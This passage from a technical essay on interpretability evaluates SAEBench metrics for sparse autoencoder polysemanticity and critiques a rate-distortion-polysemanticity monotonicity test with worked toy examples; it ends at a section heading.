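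The absorption score measures how much of the letter's direction comes from latents outside this main group. If latent $i$ has value $z_i$ and atom $d_i$, it contributes $z_i\, d_i \cdot p$. When the main latents supply less of the direction than the activation contains, the score for that token is

$$\frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}} .$$

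For "short", if the "starts with S" latent contributes 1.5 and the latent for the word itself contributes 0.5, the score is 0.25. If the "starts with S" latent contributes nothing, the score is 1. SAEBench reports 1 minus the average score, so higher is better.

Absorption also raises the exact measure $P$, so the score and $P$ should rise together. But with the thresholds that Karvonen and colleagues list, any other active latent counts if it has a positive component along $p$, however small, so many small, accidental overlaps could add up to apparent absorption. The score also misses every blend that does not involve first letters, such as an atom that merges "in French" with "is a contract".

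Härle et al. (2025) introduced the Feature Monosemanticity Score to measure how well a concept is isolated. As Filus and Pokuciński describe it, the score compares how well a classifier recognises a labelled concept when latents are removed or added. If one latent carries all the information about the concept, removing it should greatly reduce accuracy, and adding others should help little. This tests whether a single latent captures the concept, but not whether that latent also represents other concepts. A latent that represents both French and recipes could score well if no other latent carried information about French.

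### Comparing responses to several concepts

A more direct approach is to check whether different concepts activate the same units. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) lists the 80 units with the highest average activity for each labelled concept, then divides the number of units on every list by the number on at least one. For four parts of speech, this overlap was about 38% for a language model's own neurons and 18% for an SAE with 16,000 latents.

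Polysemantic units should increase the overlap, but so should units with only one meaning that are strongly active on almost all text. The overlap also misses many polysemantic units because it counts only units that appear in every list. In a dataset with 14 categories, a neuron in the top 80 for two unrelated categories, or even for 13, does not count as shared. Fereidouni and colleagues found an overlap of nearly 9% among a model's neurons on such a dataset, but this figure therefore does not estimate the share of polysemantic neurons.

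Fereidouni and colleagues instead criticise the overlap for ignoring how strongly a unit responds to each concept. They therefore propose a separability score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much probability distributions differ. The score is 0 if the unit's activity has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. On the dataset with 14 categories, the average score was 0.41 for neurons and 0.62 for the SAE with 16,000 latents.

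This score measures how well a unit distinguishes the labelled concepts, not whether it represents only one of them. A neuron with a value near 1 for cats and near 3 for cars would score 1, although it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and suggest that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic, but it is polysemantic in the sense most researchers use. Conversely, a latent that detects only commas would score close to 0 if commas were equally common in every category.

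### Changing latents and measuring the effects

SAEBench's remaining scores depend on interventions. Researchers change some latents, rebuild the activation and check how this affects a labelled concept and other concepts. If a latent represents two concepts, changing it to affect one should also affect the other.

RAVEL tests facts about cities and Nobel laureates. To change the country that a language model associates with Paris, Karvonen and colleagues copy the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris and let the model continue from the edited reconstruction. The cause score measures how often the intended answer changes, for example when the model places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often other answers stay the same, for example when the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. The final score is the average of the two, and Karvonen and colleagues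 train the selection of latents to do well on both.

If a single latent carried both country and language, copying it would change both answers, giving a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Not copying it would change neither answer, giving a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. The average is 0.5 either way, so in this simple case a score of 0.5 means the method has not separated the two facts at all. A method trained directly on these attributes reached 0.87.

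RAVEL scores depend heavily on reconstruction. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the RAVEL score and loss recovered among SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. This is probably because the language model has to work from the reconstruction alone, so an SAE that reconstructs "Paris" badly will fail even if its latents are monosemantic. The selection can also include many latents, so a good score does not require one latent per concept.

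Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. Karvonen and colleagues train it to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it relies partly on gender. They then set the latents most relevant to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

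$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}} ,$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracies on profession before and after the change, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 80% and 95%, the score is 0.57. Latents that mix gender with profession reduce the score because removing them also removes useful information. But the score is also low if gender is spread over 100 monosemantic latents, since removing 20 leaves most of it in place.

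Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. Each class has its own classifier. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after researchers set the latents most relevant to class $i$ to zero. The score is the average drop for the intended class minus the average drop for the others:

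$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) .$$

(Karvonen and colleagues print the differences with the opposite sign, but their explanation requires the sign used here.) If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy from 95% to 70% and the other classifiers' accuracy from 95% to 90%, the contribution to the score is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. Removing a latent shared by dentists and attorneys would lower the accuracy of both classifiers and reduce the difference.

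TPP also rises as reconstruction improves, with a rank correlation of 0.77 in Zhang and Wang's analysis. When Karvonen and colleagues remove latents for SCR and TPP, they add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the SAE misses most of the "dentist" direction, that direction stays in the activation and the classifier's output barely changes. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all, because of problems that appear when researchers train SAEs for longer or test them on known concepts.

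The unlearning score measures whether an SAE can be used to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a language model. Karvonen and colleagues select latents that fire often on a collection of biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia. They set these latents to negative values whenever they fire, then measure how far accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology. They consider only settings where the model still answers more than 99% of the questions it originally got right about history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Polysemantic latents make this harder if their other concepts matter for those four subjects, but a latent that combined dangerous biology with French poetry might cause no measurable harm. The score also covers only one area of knowledge, and changing a few latents may disrupt that knowledge even if the relevant concepts are spread over many more.

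### Concepts that nobody labelled

The scores that depend on labels all miss how a latent responds to text outside the labelled set. Suppose an SAE has a latent for dentists, and the labelled texts are biographies of people in several professions, with no recipes. The table shows how three variations of this latent would affect four of the scores.

| | Also fires for attorneys | Also fires for recipes | One of 50 latents, each for a different kind of dentist |
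|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic? | yes | yes | no |
| Autointerp | worse if the description omits attorneys | worse if the description omits recipes | little change |
| Sparse probing with one latent | worse | no change | worse |
| TPP with 20 latents removed | worse | no change | worse |
| Overlap between professions | worse or no change | no change | little change |

Sparse probing and TPP penalise the monosemantic latents in the last column but not the latent that mixes dentists with recipes. Adding recipe labels would fix this case, but researchers would have to suspect the connection first. Chanin describes a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, which covers more concepts but still only those that someone has labelled.

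Labelled tests also leave out most of an SAE's latents. Sparse probing with 35 questions and one latent per question uses at most 35 latents, or 0.05% of an SAE with 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled scores cover only a fraction of the latents and of the concepts in a language model. Autointerp can sample any latent that fires, but it depends on descriptions that may omit rarer concepts.

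The scores also rank SAEs differently. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between autointerp and loss recovered across 246 SAEs, and −0.88 among the narrowest. Because RAVEL closely follows loss recovered, choosing an SAE by its RAVEL score will often mean accepting a worse autointerp score. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine their scores into a single number, because any weights would be arbitrary and could hide such tradeoffs.

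## What condition must a proxy meet, and which proxies meet it?

Mencattini and colleagues propose that a proxy for polysemanticity must reflect how polysemanticity trades off against rate and distortion. If one SAE uses fewer active latents than another and still makes smaller errors, they expect it to be more polysemantic, and a proxy should rank it as more polysemantic too. They tested nine scores from SAEBench against this condition, and none clearly met it.

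### The lowest rate within two budgets

The condition comes from a setting where the true concepts are known, so anyone can compute $P$. Fix a class $\Theta$ of SAEs, such as all those with a given width. The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is the lowest rate of any SAE in the class that keeps its distortion within a budget $D_0$ and its polysemanticity within a budget $P_0$:

$$R^\star(D_0, P_0) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\theta) \le D_0, \;\; P(\theta) \le P_0 .$$

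If no SAE in the class meets both budgets, the value is infinite. A matching function $D^\star(R_0, P_0)$ gives the lowest distortion within a rate budget and a polysemanticity budget.

In the earlier example, 30% of inputs are French contracts and the SAE has two latents. With a distortion budget of 0.3 and a polysemanticity budget of 0, the lowest rate is 0.8, which is the rate of the SAE with separate latents for "in French" and "is a contract". Raising the polysemanticity budget to 0.25 allows the SAE that merges these two concepts, and the lowest rate falls to 0.6. If we then tighten the distortion budget to 0.2, the merged SAE still meets both budgets, but no monosemantic SAE with two latents meets the distortion budget, so $R^\star(0.2, 0)$ is infinite.

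The idea of adding a third quantity to rate and distortion comes from research on image compression. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) added perceptual quality, defined by how far the distribution of reconstructed images is from the distribution of real ones. Neither low distortion nor good perceptual quality guarantees the other. For example, a decoder that ignored its input and produced a random natural image would have perfect perceptual quality but very high distortion.

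Blau and Michaeli also prove that, with squared error, perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the distortion at the same rate. SAEs of a fixed width have no such limit, as the infinite value above shows. The more important difference for measurement is that researchers can collect and compare samples of real and reconstructed images, but they cannot collect the concept directions that $P$ requires.

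### Why a looser budget never raises the minimum

The monotonicity theorem of Mencattini and colleagues has three parts:

- for a fixed polysemanticity budget, the lowest rate never rises as the distortion budget grows;
- for a fixed distortion budget, the lowest rate never rises as the polysemanticity budget grows;
- for a fixed rate budget, the lowest distortion never rises as the polysemanticity budget grows.

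The proof is short. Take two distortion budgets, $D_1 \le D_2$, and keep the polysemanticity budget at $P_0$. Any SAE that meets the tighter budget also meets the looser one, so the sets of SAEs that qualify are nested:

$$\{\theta : D(\theta) \le D_1,\ P(\theta) \le P_0\} \subseteq \{\theta : D(\theta) \le D_2,\ P(\theta) \le P_0\} .$$

The larger set contains every SAE in the smaller set, so its lowest rate cannot be higher. Therefore $R^\star(D_2, P_0) \le R^\star(D_1, P_0)$, which proves the first part. The same argument with two polysemanticity budgets proves the second part, and the same argument minimising distortion instead of rate proves the third.

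None of this uses the toy model's assumptions, such as concept directions at right angles. But the theorem is weak, since a constant function would satisfy it. Blau and Michaeli prove more about their function, showing that under mild conditions it is convex and that requiring perfect perceptual quality strictly raises the lowest rate for at least one distortion limit. For SAEs, the evidence that monosemanticity involves a real tradeoff comes from the toy results on co-occurrence.

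In the toy model's monosemantic case, where $P_0 = 0$, the lowest rate falls in steps as the distortion budget grows. In the French contracts example, the rate stays at 0.8 for budgets from 0.3 up to 0.4, where it drops to 0.7. A budget of 0.35 allows no lower rate than a budget of 0.3, because no monosemantic SAE has a distortion between 0.3 and 0.4.

In their experiment with 20 artificial concepts, Mencattini and colleagues allowed one to eight active latents and used seven random seeds. The monosemantic frontier was again shaped like a staircase. As the theory predicts, the penalty for monosemanticity grew as inputs with several concepts became more common.

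### From the theorem to a test

Nobody can compute $P$ in a language model, so Mencattini and colleagues turn the theorem into a requirement for proxies. The argument from nested sets also works when minimising polysemanticity. Let $P^\star(R_0, D_0)$ be the lowest polysemanticity within a rate budget and a distortion budget. Loosening either budget cannot raise it. In the French contracts example, budgets of 0.6 for rate and 0.2 for distortion admit only polysemantic SAEs, and the lowest $P$ is 0.25. With budgets of 0.8 and 0.3, the monosemantic SAE qualifies and the lowest $P$ is 0.

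If a proxy $\hat P$ tracks polysemanticity, its lowest attainable value should also not rise as the budgets loosen. To test this on a finite collection of SAEs, they treat each SAE's own rate and distortion as its budgets and compare SAEs directly. This comparison goes beyond the theorem, which covers only the least polysemantic SAE within each budget.

Their first statistic uses dominated pairs. SAEs $i$ and $j$ form a dominated pair if $R_i \le R_j$ and $D_i \le D_j$, with at least one of the two strictly smaller. SAE $i$ has the tighter budgets, so its proxy value should be at least as high as that of $j$. The violation rate is the share of dominated pairs for which it is lower:

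$$V(\hat P) = \frac{\text{number of dominated pairs with } \hat P_i < \hat P_j}{\text{number of dominated pairs}} .$$

A faithful proxy should have $V = 0$, and random scores would give about ½. Ties do not count as violations.

The second statistic covers the whole collection. Rank the SAEs by rate and by distortion, add the two ranks for each SAE, and compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the proxy. (Spearman correlation compares orderings: it is 1 if two orderings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other.) Then change the sign:

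$$\rho(\hat P) = -\,\text{corr}_{\text{Spearman}}\bigl(\text{rank}(R_i) + \text{rank}(D_i),\ \hat P_i\bigr) .$$

A faithful proxy should have $\rho$ near 1. Mencattini and colleagues report both statistics because a proxy can show a good overall trend but still reverse the order within some pairs, or order a few pairs correctly without showing any trend.

Consider four invented SAEs, with 1 minus the autointerp score as the proxy, so that a higher value should mean more polysemanticity.

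| SAE | Rate | Distortion | Autointerp | Proxy | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.5 |
| X | 20 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| Y | 40 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 6.5 |
| Z | 40 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 4.5 |

There are three dominated pairs. X has the same rate as W and less distortion, X has a lower rate and less distortion than Y, and Z has the same rate as Y and less distortion. The other three pairs don't count, because in each one SAE has the lower rate and the other has the lower distortion. The proxy is lower for X than for W or Y, which gives two violations. It is higher for Z than for Y, as predicted, so $V = 2/3$.

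For the second statistic, SAEs with equal rates share a rank, so W and X each get 1.5 and Y and Z each get 3.5. From lowest to highest, the SAEs are in the order X, Z, W, Y by sum of ranks and X, Y, Z, W by the proxy. The Spearman correlation between these orders is 0.4, so $\rho = -0.4$. Both statistics indicate that this proxy moves against the predicted direction.

### The audit of nine scores

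For this test, Mencattini and colleagues took TopK and ReLU SAEs for Gemma, along with their scores, from Karvonen and colleagues instead of training their own language-model SAEs.

| Score | $V$ on TopK | $V$ on ReLU | $\rho$ on TopK | $\rho$ on ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.351 | 0.709 | +0.19 | −0.30 |
| Splitting | 0.441 | 0.411 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| Absorption | 0.480 | 0.766 | +0.18 | −0.23 |
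| Isolation | 0.520 | 0.778 | +0.11 | −0.39 |
| TPP | 0.525 | 0.862 | +0.13 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 0.614 | 0.855 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Disentanglement | 0.733 | 0.857 | −0.00 | −0.49 |
| Unlearning | 0.762 | 0.788 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Autointerp | 0.886 | 0.993 | −0.68 | −0.63 |

The nine scores seem to come from only seven evaluations. Karvonen and colleagues call RAVEL's final score disentanglement and one of its two components isolation. Absorption and splitting both come from the first-letter test.

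On TopK SAEs, sparse probing has the best $V$ and splitting the best $\rho$, but both are far from the values a faithful proxy should have. Autointerp and unlearning are clearly inverted. Mencattini and colleagues describe isolation, TPP and absorption as roughly uncorrelated with the predicted direction. They also write that only splitting and sparse probing have both $V$ below ½ and a positive $\rho$, but by their own numbers absorption does too, with a $\rho$ almost identical to sparse probing's. All three show weak agreement at best, and the table gives no margins of error.

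On ReLU SAEs, no score passes on both statistics. Eight of the nine scores, including sparse probing, have a $V$ above 0.7. The ninth, splitting, has a $V$ of 0.411 but a slightly negative $\rho$. So the scores that did best on one kind of SAE don't do well on the other, except perhaps splitting.

For disentanglement on TopK SAEs, 73% of the pairs are in the wrong order, yet $\rho$ is zero. Both can be true because the two statistics use different comparisons. Among TopK SAEs of one width, allowing more active latents raises the rate and lowers the distortion, so the sum of ranks barely changes. Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores improve considerably as the number of active latents increases. This variation can obscure any relation between the scores and the sum of ranks, whereas $V$ ignores pairs in which one SAE has a higher rate and lower distortion than the other.

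Mencattini and colleagues do not state how many SAEs they compared, but they probably included others besides the 18 TopK SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B at three widths and six sparsity levels. Those 18 SAEs make only 153 pairs, and the values of $V$ for TPP and isolation, 0.525 and 0.520, are too close together for so few pairs. If every score covers the same SAEs, there must be at least 167 dominated pairs, and all nine TopK values are consistent with a total of 202. The other SAEs could be checkpoints saved during training, which Karvonen and colleagues released for some of the TopK and ReLU SAEs, or SAEs from the first version of the suite.

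### Which way round were the scores?

These results depend on how Mencattini and colleagues entered the scores. The test requires a proxy that is higher for more polysemantic SAEs, but most SAEBench scores are higher for better SAEs, so those scores must be reversed, as in the invented example. Mencattini and colleagues do not say whether they reversed them.

Reversing a score turns $V$ into $1 - V$, apart from ties, and changes the sign of $\rho$. Without the reversal, the invented proxy would have had $V = 1/3$ and $\rho = +0.4$. If the TopK figures for autointerp came from the unreversed score, the correct values would be $V = 0.114$ and $\rho = +0.68$, and autointerp would be the best score in the audit instead of the worst.

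Other SAEBench results suggest that they did reverse the autointerp score. If two fully trained TopK SAEs have the same width, the one with more active latents will normally have less distortion, so neither dominates the other. Dominated pairs must therefore mostly differ in width or, if the audit included checkpoints, in amount of training. The dominating SAE will tend to be wider or trained for longer, and may have fewer active latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that autointerp scores improve with greater width, more training and fewer active latents, so the dominating SAE should usually score better. This gives a high $V$ if the score is reversed and a low one if it isn't. The reported values, 0.886 and 0.993, fit the reversed score.

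Absorption may have been entered the wrong way round. Karvonen and colleagues usually plot 1 minus absorption, so that higher is better, but one of their earlier charts shows the raw score, where lower is better. They found that absorption worsens with greater width, longer training and fewer active latents. The first SAE in a dominated pair should therefore usually have more absorption, and a correctly oriented proxy should have a $V$ well below ½. The reported values of $V$ are 0.480 for TopK and 0.766 for ReLU.

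One possible explanation is that Mencattini and colleagues reversed the raw absorption scores along with everything else, so that more absorption counted as less polysemanticity. Undoing this would change the ReLU values to about 0.23 for $V$ and +0.23 for $\rho$, making absorption the best score on ReLU SAEs, but would make little difference on TopK. This is only an inference from average trends, which the SAEs in the audit may not follow.

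It is unclear whether more splitting should count as more or less polysemanticity. More splitting could mean narrower latents, which sounds less polysemantic, but Mencattini and colleagues use "splitting" for a kind of polysemanticity. Once corrected, $V$ lies between 0.41 and 0.59 whichever way they entered it, so splitting is close to chance.

### What the authors conclude

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that "no widely-adopted SAE metric clearly tracks the RDP-predicted direction" (RDP is rate-distortion-polysemanticity). Their reported numbers support this, though correcting the orientation of the absorption metric could improve its result. Chanin audited the same suite with different tests and also found most of its scores less reliable than researchers assume. He rated a newer version of sparse probing the most reliable.

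They find it striking that autointerp does worst, because they consider it by far the most expensive score in the suite. Whether it is depends on whether expense means time or money. In the timings that Karvonen and colleagues give for SAEs with about 16,000 latents, autointerp takes 9 minutes per SAE, absorption takes 26 and RAVEL takes 45. But autointerp also requires many calls to a commercial language model, and the timings do not include their price.

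Mencattini and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient for a proxy to be faithful, so a proxy that meets it might still measure something else. They present the audit as evidence that current evaluations are misaligned with polysemanticity, not as a measurement of how interpretable the SAEs are.

They suggest building measures on semantically controlled data, in which researchers control the concepts, instead of relying on labelled concepts or a language model's judgement. They don't set out a design, but their theory suggests one. Researchers could prepare several versions of a text collection that differ mainly in how often French texts are also contracts, train SAEs of the same size on each, and check whether a proxy falls as the combination becomes rarer. They would then know which way the proxy should move from how they changed the data, and would not have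 to infer it from each SAE's rate and distortion.

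## What does passing or failing that condition show?

Passing or failing this condition shows little about whether a proxy measures polysemanticity. A score that ignores the latents can pass perfectly, and the exact measure $P$ can fail. Mencattini and colleagues accept that passing is not enough, but they write that the condition lets researchers take a set of proxies and "rule out the ones that cannot be tracking polysemanticity at all". The objections below are not from their paper, but a short calculation is enough to check each one.

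### The theorem holds for any score

The monotonicity theorem depends only on the fact that a looser budget admits every SAE that a tighter one admits. The proof doesn't use what $P$ measures, so it would still work if we gave each SAE a random number and called that its polysemanticity.

Mencattini and colleagues reason that if a proxy were faithful, the theorem would force its lowest value to fall as the budgets loosen, or at least not to rise. This is true, but it is equally true of an unfaithful proxy. The four invented SAEs from the earlier example show this. Their proxy values were 0.20 for W, 0.14 for X, 0.18 for Y and 0.19 for Z, and the proxy ordered two of the three dominated pairs against the prediction. Now take the lowest proxy value among all the SAEs that meet each one's budgets:

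- W's budgets admit W and X, so the lowest value is 0.14.
- X's budgets admit only X, so it is 0.14.
- Y's budgets admit X, Y and Z, so it is 0.14.
- Z's budgets admit only Z, so it is 0.19.

Loosening the budgets from X's to W's or Y's leaves the lowest value unchanged, and loosening them from Z's to Y's lowers it. The proxy therefore satisfies the theorem, although its violation rate is 2/3. At one point Mencattini and colleagues call $V$ the "envelope-violation rate", where the envelope is this set of lowest values. But if they had computed $V$ from the envelope, it would have been zero for all nine scores.

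The image compression theorem that inspired this one has the same limitation. Blau and Michaeli prove monotonicity without using any property of their perceptual measure, which measures the difference between two distributions. They need such a property only to prove that their function is convex, meaning that its value halfway between two budgets is never above the average of its values at those budgets. For that proof, they assume that the perceptual measure is convex in its second argument.

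A convexity test could therefore tell some measures apart, but it would not help with SAEs because the exact measure fails it. In the first French contracts example, the lowest monosemantic rate at a distortion budget of 0.35 is 0.8, which is above 0.75, the average of the lowest rates at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4.

### The exact measure can fail

Mencattini and colleagues wanted a test that proxies could fail, so they compared individual SAEs instead of lowest values. But the theorem gives no reason to expect individual SAEs to follow the predicted order, and even the exact measure need not follow that order.

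Suppose a network represents two concepts along orthogonal directions, "in French" along $v_1$ and "is a contract" along $v_2$. SAE A has one atom along each direction. SAE B has three atoms, along $v_1+v_2$, $v_1-v_2$ and $v_2-v_1$. SAE B reconstructs a letter in French from half of the first atom and half of the second, because $\tfrac12(v_1+v_2)+\tfrac12(v_1-v_2)=v_1$. It reconstructs a contract in English from half of the first and half of the third, and a contract in French from the first atom alone. A ReLU encoder without biases can produce these codes.

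Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. A is monosemantic, so $P=0$. Each of B's atoms is an equal mix of the two concepts, apart from signs, so $P=0.5$. Let $p_1$ be the share of inputs that are in French but not contracts, $p_2$ the share that are contracts in other languages, and $p_{12}$ the share that are French contracts. The rates are

$$R_A = p_1 + p_2 + 2p_{12}, \qquad R_B = 2p_1 + 2p_2 + p_{12} .$$

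If $p_1=p_2=0.3$ and $p_{12}=0.1$, A has a rate of 0.8 and B has a rate of 1.3. A has the lower rate and the same distortion, so the test predicts that A is at least as polysemantic as B, but A is less polysemantic. This is the only dominated pair, so the exact measure gets $V=1$ and $\rho=-1$, the worst possible results.

If instead $p_1=p_2=0.1$ and $p_{12}=0.6$, A's rate is 1.4 and B's is 1.0. B then dominates A, and the exact measure gets perfect results, $V=0$ and $\rho=1$. The atoms and their polysemanticity are the same in both cases. In general, the exact measure fails on this pair if French contracts are rarer than the other French texts and the other contracts combined, and passes if they are more common.

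The theorem still holds in the first case. A also fits within B's budgets, so the lowest polysemanticity within them is 0, the same as within A's. B just isn't the least polysemantic SAE within its budgets. The failure doesn't depend on A having fewer latents, because we could add a third latent to A that points along $v_1$ and never fires, without changing A's rate or score.

The exact measure can also give intermediate results. Let SAE C have atoms along $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_1+v_2$, with exactly one latent active for each input that contains a concept, which requires an encoder with biases. SAE C also reconstructs every input perfectly.

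| SAE | $P$ | Rate if French contracts are rare | Rate if they are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Exact measure's $V$ | | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Exact measure's $\rho$ | | −0.5 | +0.5 |

When French contracts are rare, the exact measure does almost as badly as the unlearning score did in the audit of TopK SAEs. In a language model, researchers can measure the rates and distortions of their SAEs but not $P$, so they don't know what violation rate a faithful proxy would have. This means they cannot treat a high violation rate as evidence against a proxy.

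When French contracts are rare, A is just as accurate as B and uses fewer latents, so one might object that nobody would choose B. The same objection applies to the second SAE in every dominated pair, since the first is at least as good on both rate and distortion. The second SAE may be dominated because it uses its extra rate and error to keep concepts separate, as the test assumes, or because it is just a worse SAE.

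### Passing without looking at a latent

A score that adds an SAE's rank by rate to its rank by distortion and negates the sum is useless as a measure of polysemanticity. For the four invented SAEs, this score is −5.5 for W, −3.5 for X, −6.5 for Y and −4.5 for Z.

This score always gets $V=0$. In a dominated pair, the first SAE is no worse on either rank and better on at least one, so its sum is smaller and its score is higher, as the test requires. The score also always gets $\rho=1$, unless all the sums are equal, because $\rho$ measures how closely a proxy follows the negative of this same sum of ranks. Computing the score does not require the atoms, the text or a description of any latent.

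The score cannot distinguish between SAEs with equal rate and distortion. For example, if $p_1=p_2=0.2$ and $p_{12}=0.4$, A and B both have a rate of 1.2 and a distortion of 0, so they get the same score even though one is monosemantic and the other mixes both concepts in every atom. The audit would not penalise this tie, because neither SAE dominates the other and $V$ leaves the pair out.

A perfect $\rho$ is therefore a strange goal, because a proxy that achieves it ranks the SAEs exactly as their rates and distortions already do and adds nothing to the comparison. Mencattini and colleagues introduced polysemanticity as a third quantity because rate and distortion do not reveal it. If they are right, a good proxy should sometimes rank the SAEs differently.

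### Most of the comparisons are between widths

The theorem applies to one class of SAEs at a time, such as all SAEs of a given width. But fully trained SAEs of the same width and design rarely form dominated pairs.

Karvonen and colleagues made 18 fully trained TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, one for each combination of three widths and six limits on the number of active latents. If distortion falls whenever the width or the limit rises, as it normally does, the first SAE in every dominated pair is the wider one. Under this pattern, SAEs of the same width never form a dominated pair, but any two with the same limit and different widths do, which gives 18 pairs. A wider SAE with a lower limit may also dominate a narrower one with a higher limit, which could add as many as 45 more.

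On these SAEs, $V$ would therefore measure only how a score changes with width, or in some pairs with width and a lower limit on active latents together. A score would get $V=1$ if it rated the wider SAE as less polysemantic in every pair, and $V=0$ if it rated the wider SAE as more polysemantic in every pair, whatever it measures.

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Autointerp and loss recovered generally improved with width for every architecture. They found the same in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, for widths from about 16,000 to a million latents on two sizes of Gemma 2. Absorption worsened with width, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. In Gemma Scope, scores for spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) also fell as width increased.

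The trend with width probably explains much of autointerp's poor result in the audit. Autointerp also tends to be better when fewer latents are active, which adds to the effect because the dominating SAE never has the higher rate of active latents. This is an inference, since Mencattini and colleagues do not list the SAEs they compared.

Width, however, does not explain all the results. SCR and TPP generally get worse in wider SAEs, so with the usual orientation their violation rates should be below ½, but their rates on TopK SAEs were slightly above ½. SCR did improve for ReLU SAEs when the width rose from 16,000 to 65,000, which fits its high violation rate on those SAEs.

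The 18 TopK SAEs can form at most 63 dominated pairs, which is too few to produce the audit's percentages. So the audit probably also included training checkpoints or SAEs from the first version of the suite, and either would create new problems. The theorem assumes that the concept directions and the co-occurrence law are the same for every SAE, but in the first version Karvonen and colleagues used more than one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and SAEs from different layers reconstruct different activations.

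Checkpoints are a problem because a trained SAE can dominate its untrained version. An untrained SAE normally has random atoms. In the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, the largest squared cosine between a random atom and any of 100,000 concept directions would be about 0.01, so $P$ would be about 0.99. A trained TopK SAE has the same rate as its untrained version and lower distortion, so it dominates. The test predicts that the trained SAE is at least as polysemantic, with a $P$ of 0.99 or more. If training brought the atoms any closer to real concepts, the exact measure would fail the test on this pair.

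Mencattini and colleagues show an artificial example in which training has the opposite effect. Their SAE starts nearly monosemantic and becomes polysemantic as its distortion falls. That fits the prediction, but an SAE for a language model cannot start near the true concepts, because nobody knows them.

### Does more width reduce polysemanticity?

Autointerp may improve with width because wider SAEs are less polysemantic. If so, the test would penalise autointerp for ranking the SAEs correctly. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with two correlated concepts and found that an SAE with one latent mixed the concepts, while an SAE with two latents recovered both perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. For the positive correlation, they used the same weak sparsity penalty that had produced mixing in the smaller SAE.

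The exact measure can fail for this reason even when every SAE has the lowest possible distortion for its width and its limit on active latents. Suppose 25% of inputs are French texts that are not contracts, 25% are contracts in other languages, 5% are French contracts, 30% are recipes in other languages, and 15% contain none of these concepts. Suppose also that the SAEs have no biases and can activate only one latent per input.

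With two latents, the lowest distortion comes from one atom for recipes and one halfway between "in French" and "is a contract". The second, blended atom reconstructs French contracts exactly and leaves an error of ½ for the other French texts and the other contracts, so the distortion is 0.25. The best monosemantic SAE has a distortion of 0.30. The recipe atom scores 0 and the blended atom scores 0.5, so $P=0.25$.

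With three latents, the best SAE has an almost pure atom for each concept. Completely pure atoms would give a distortion of 0.05, because the SAE would miss half of every French contract. A slight tilt in one atom reduces this to 0.04, and $P$ is about 0.01. Both SAEs have a rate of 0.85, since one latent is active whenever any concept is present. The wider SAE therefore dominates the narrower one and is far less polysemantic, so the exact measure violates the predicted order.

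More width can also increase polysemanticity, as when an SAE gained a "French contract" atom alongside separate atoms for the two concepts. As real SAEs get wider, hedging falls and absorption rises. Nobody knows which has the larger effect on $P$, so a faithful proxy could show wider SAEs as either more or less polysemantic.

A score can also follow the predicted order for the wrong reason. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the decline in SCR and similar scores in wider SAEs. If a wide SAE splits one concept's latent into many narrow ones, a test that removes a fixed number of latents will remove less of the concept, even if every latent is monosemantic. To check whether the decline came only from removing a smaller fraction of the latents, they varied the number removed from 5 to 500. SCR still declined for most architectures, which suggests that wider SAEs spread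 or mix concepts but does not show which.

Splitting may also help explain why sparse probing had the lowest violation rate on TopK SAEs. Sparse probing uses only one latent per concept, so an SAE scores lower when it divides a concept among several. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs always scored lower in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, while results in later layers were mixed. If splitting caused that decline, sparse probing would seem to pass the test because it scores narrower latents as if they were more polysemantic.

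### Comparing different designs of the same width

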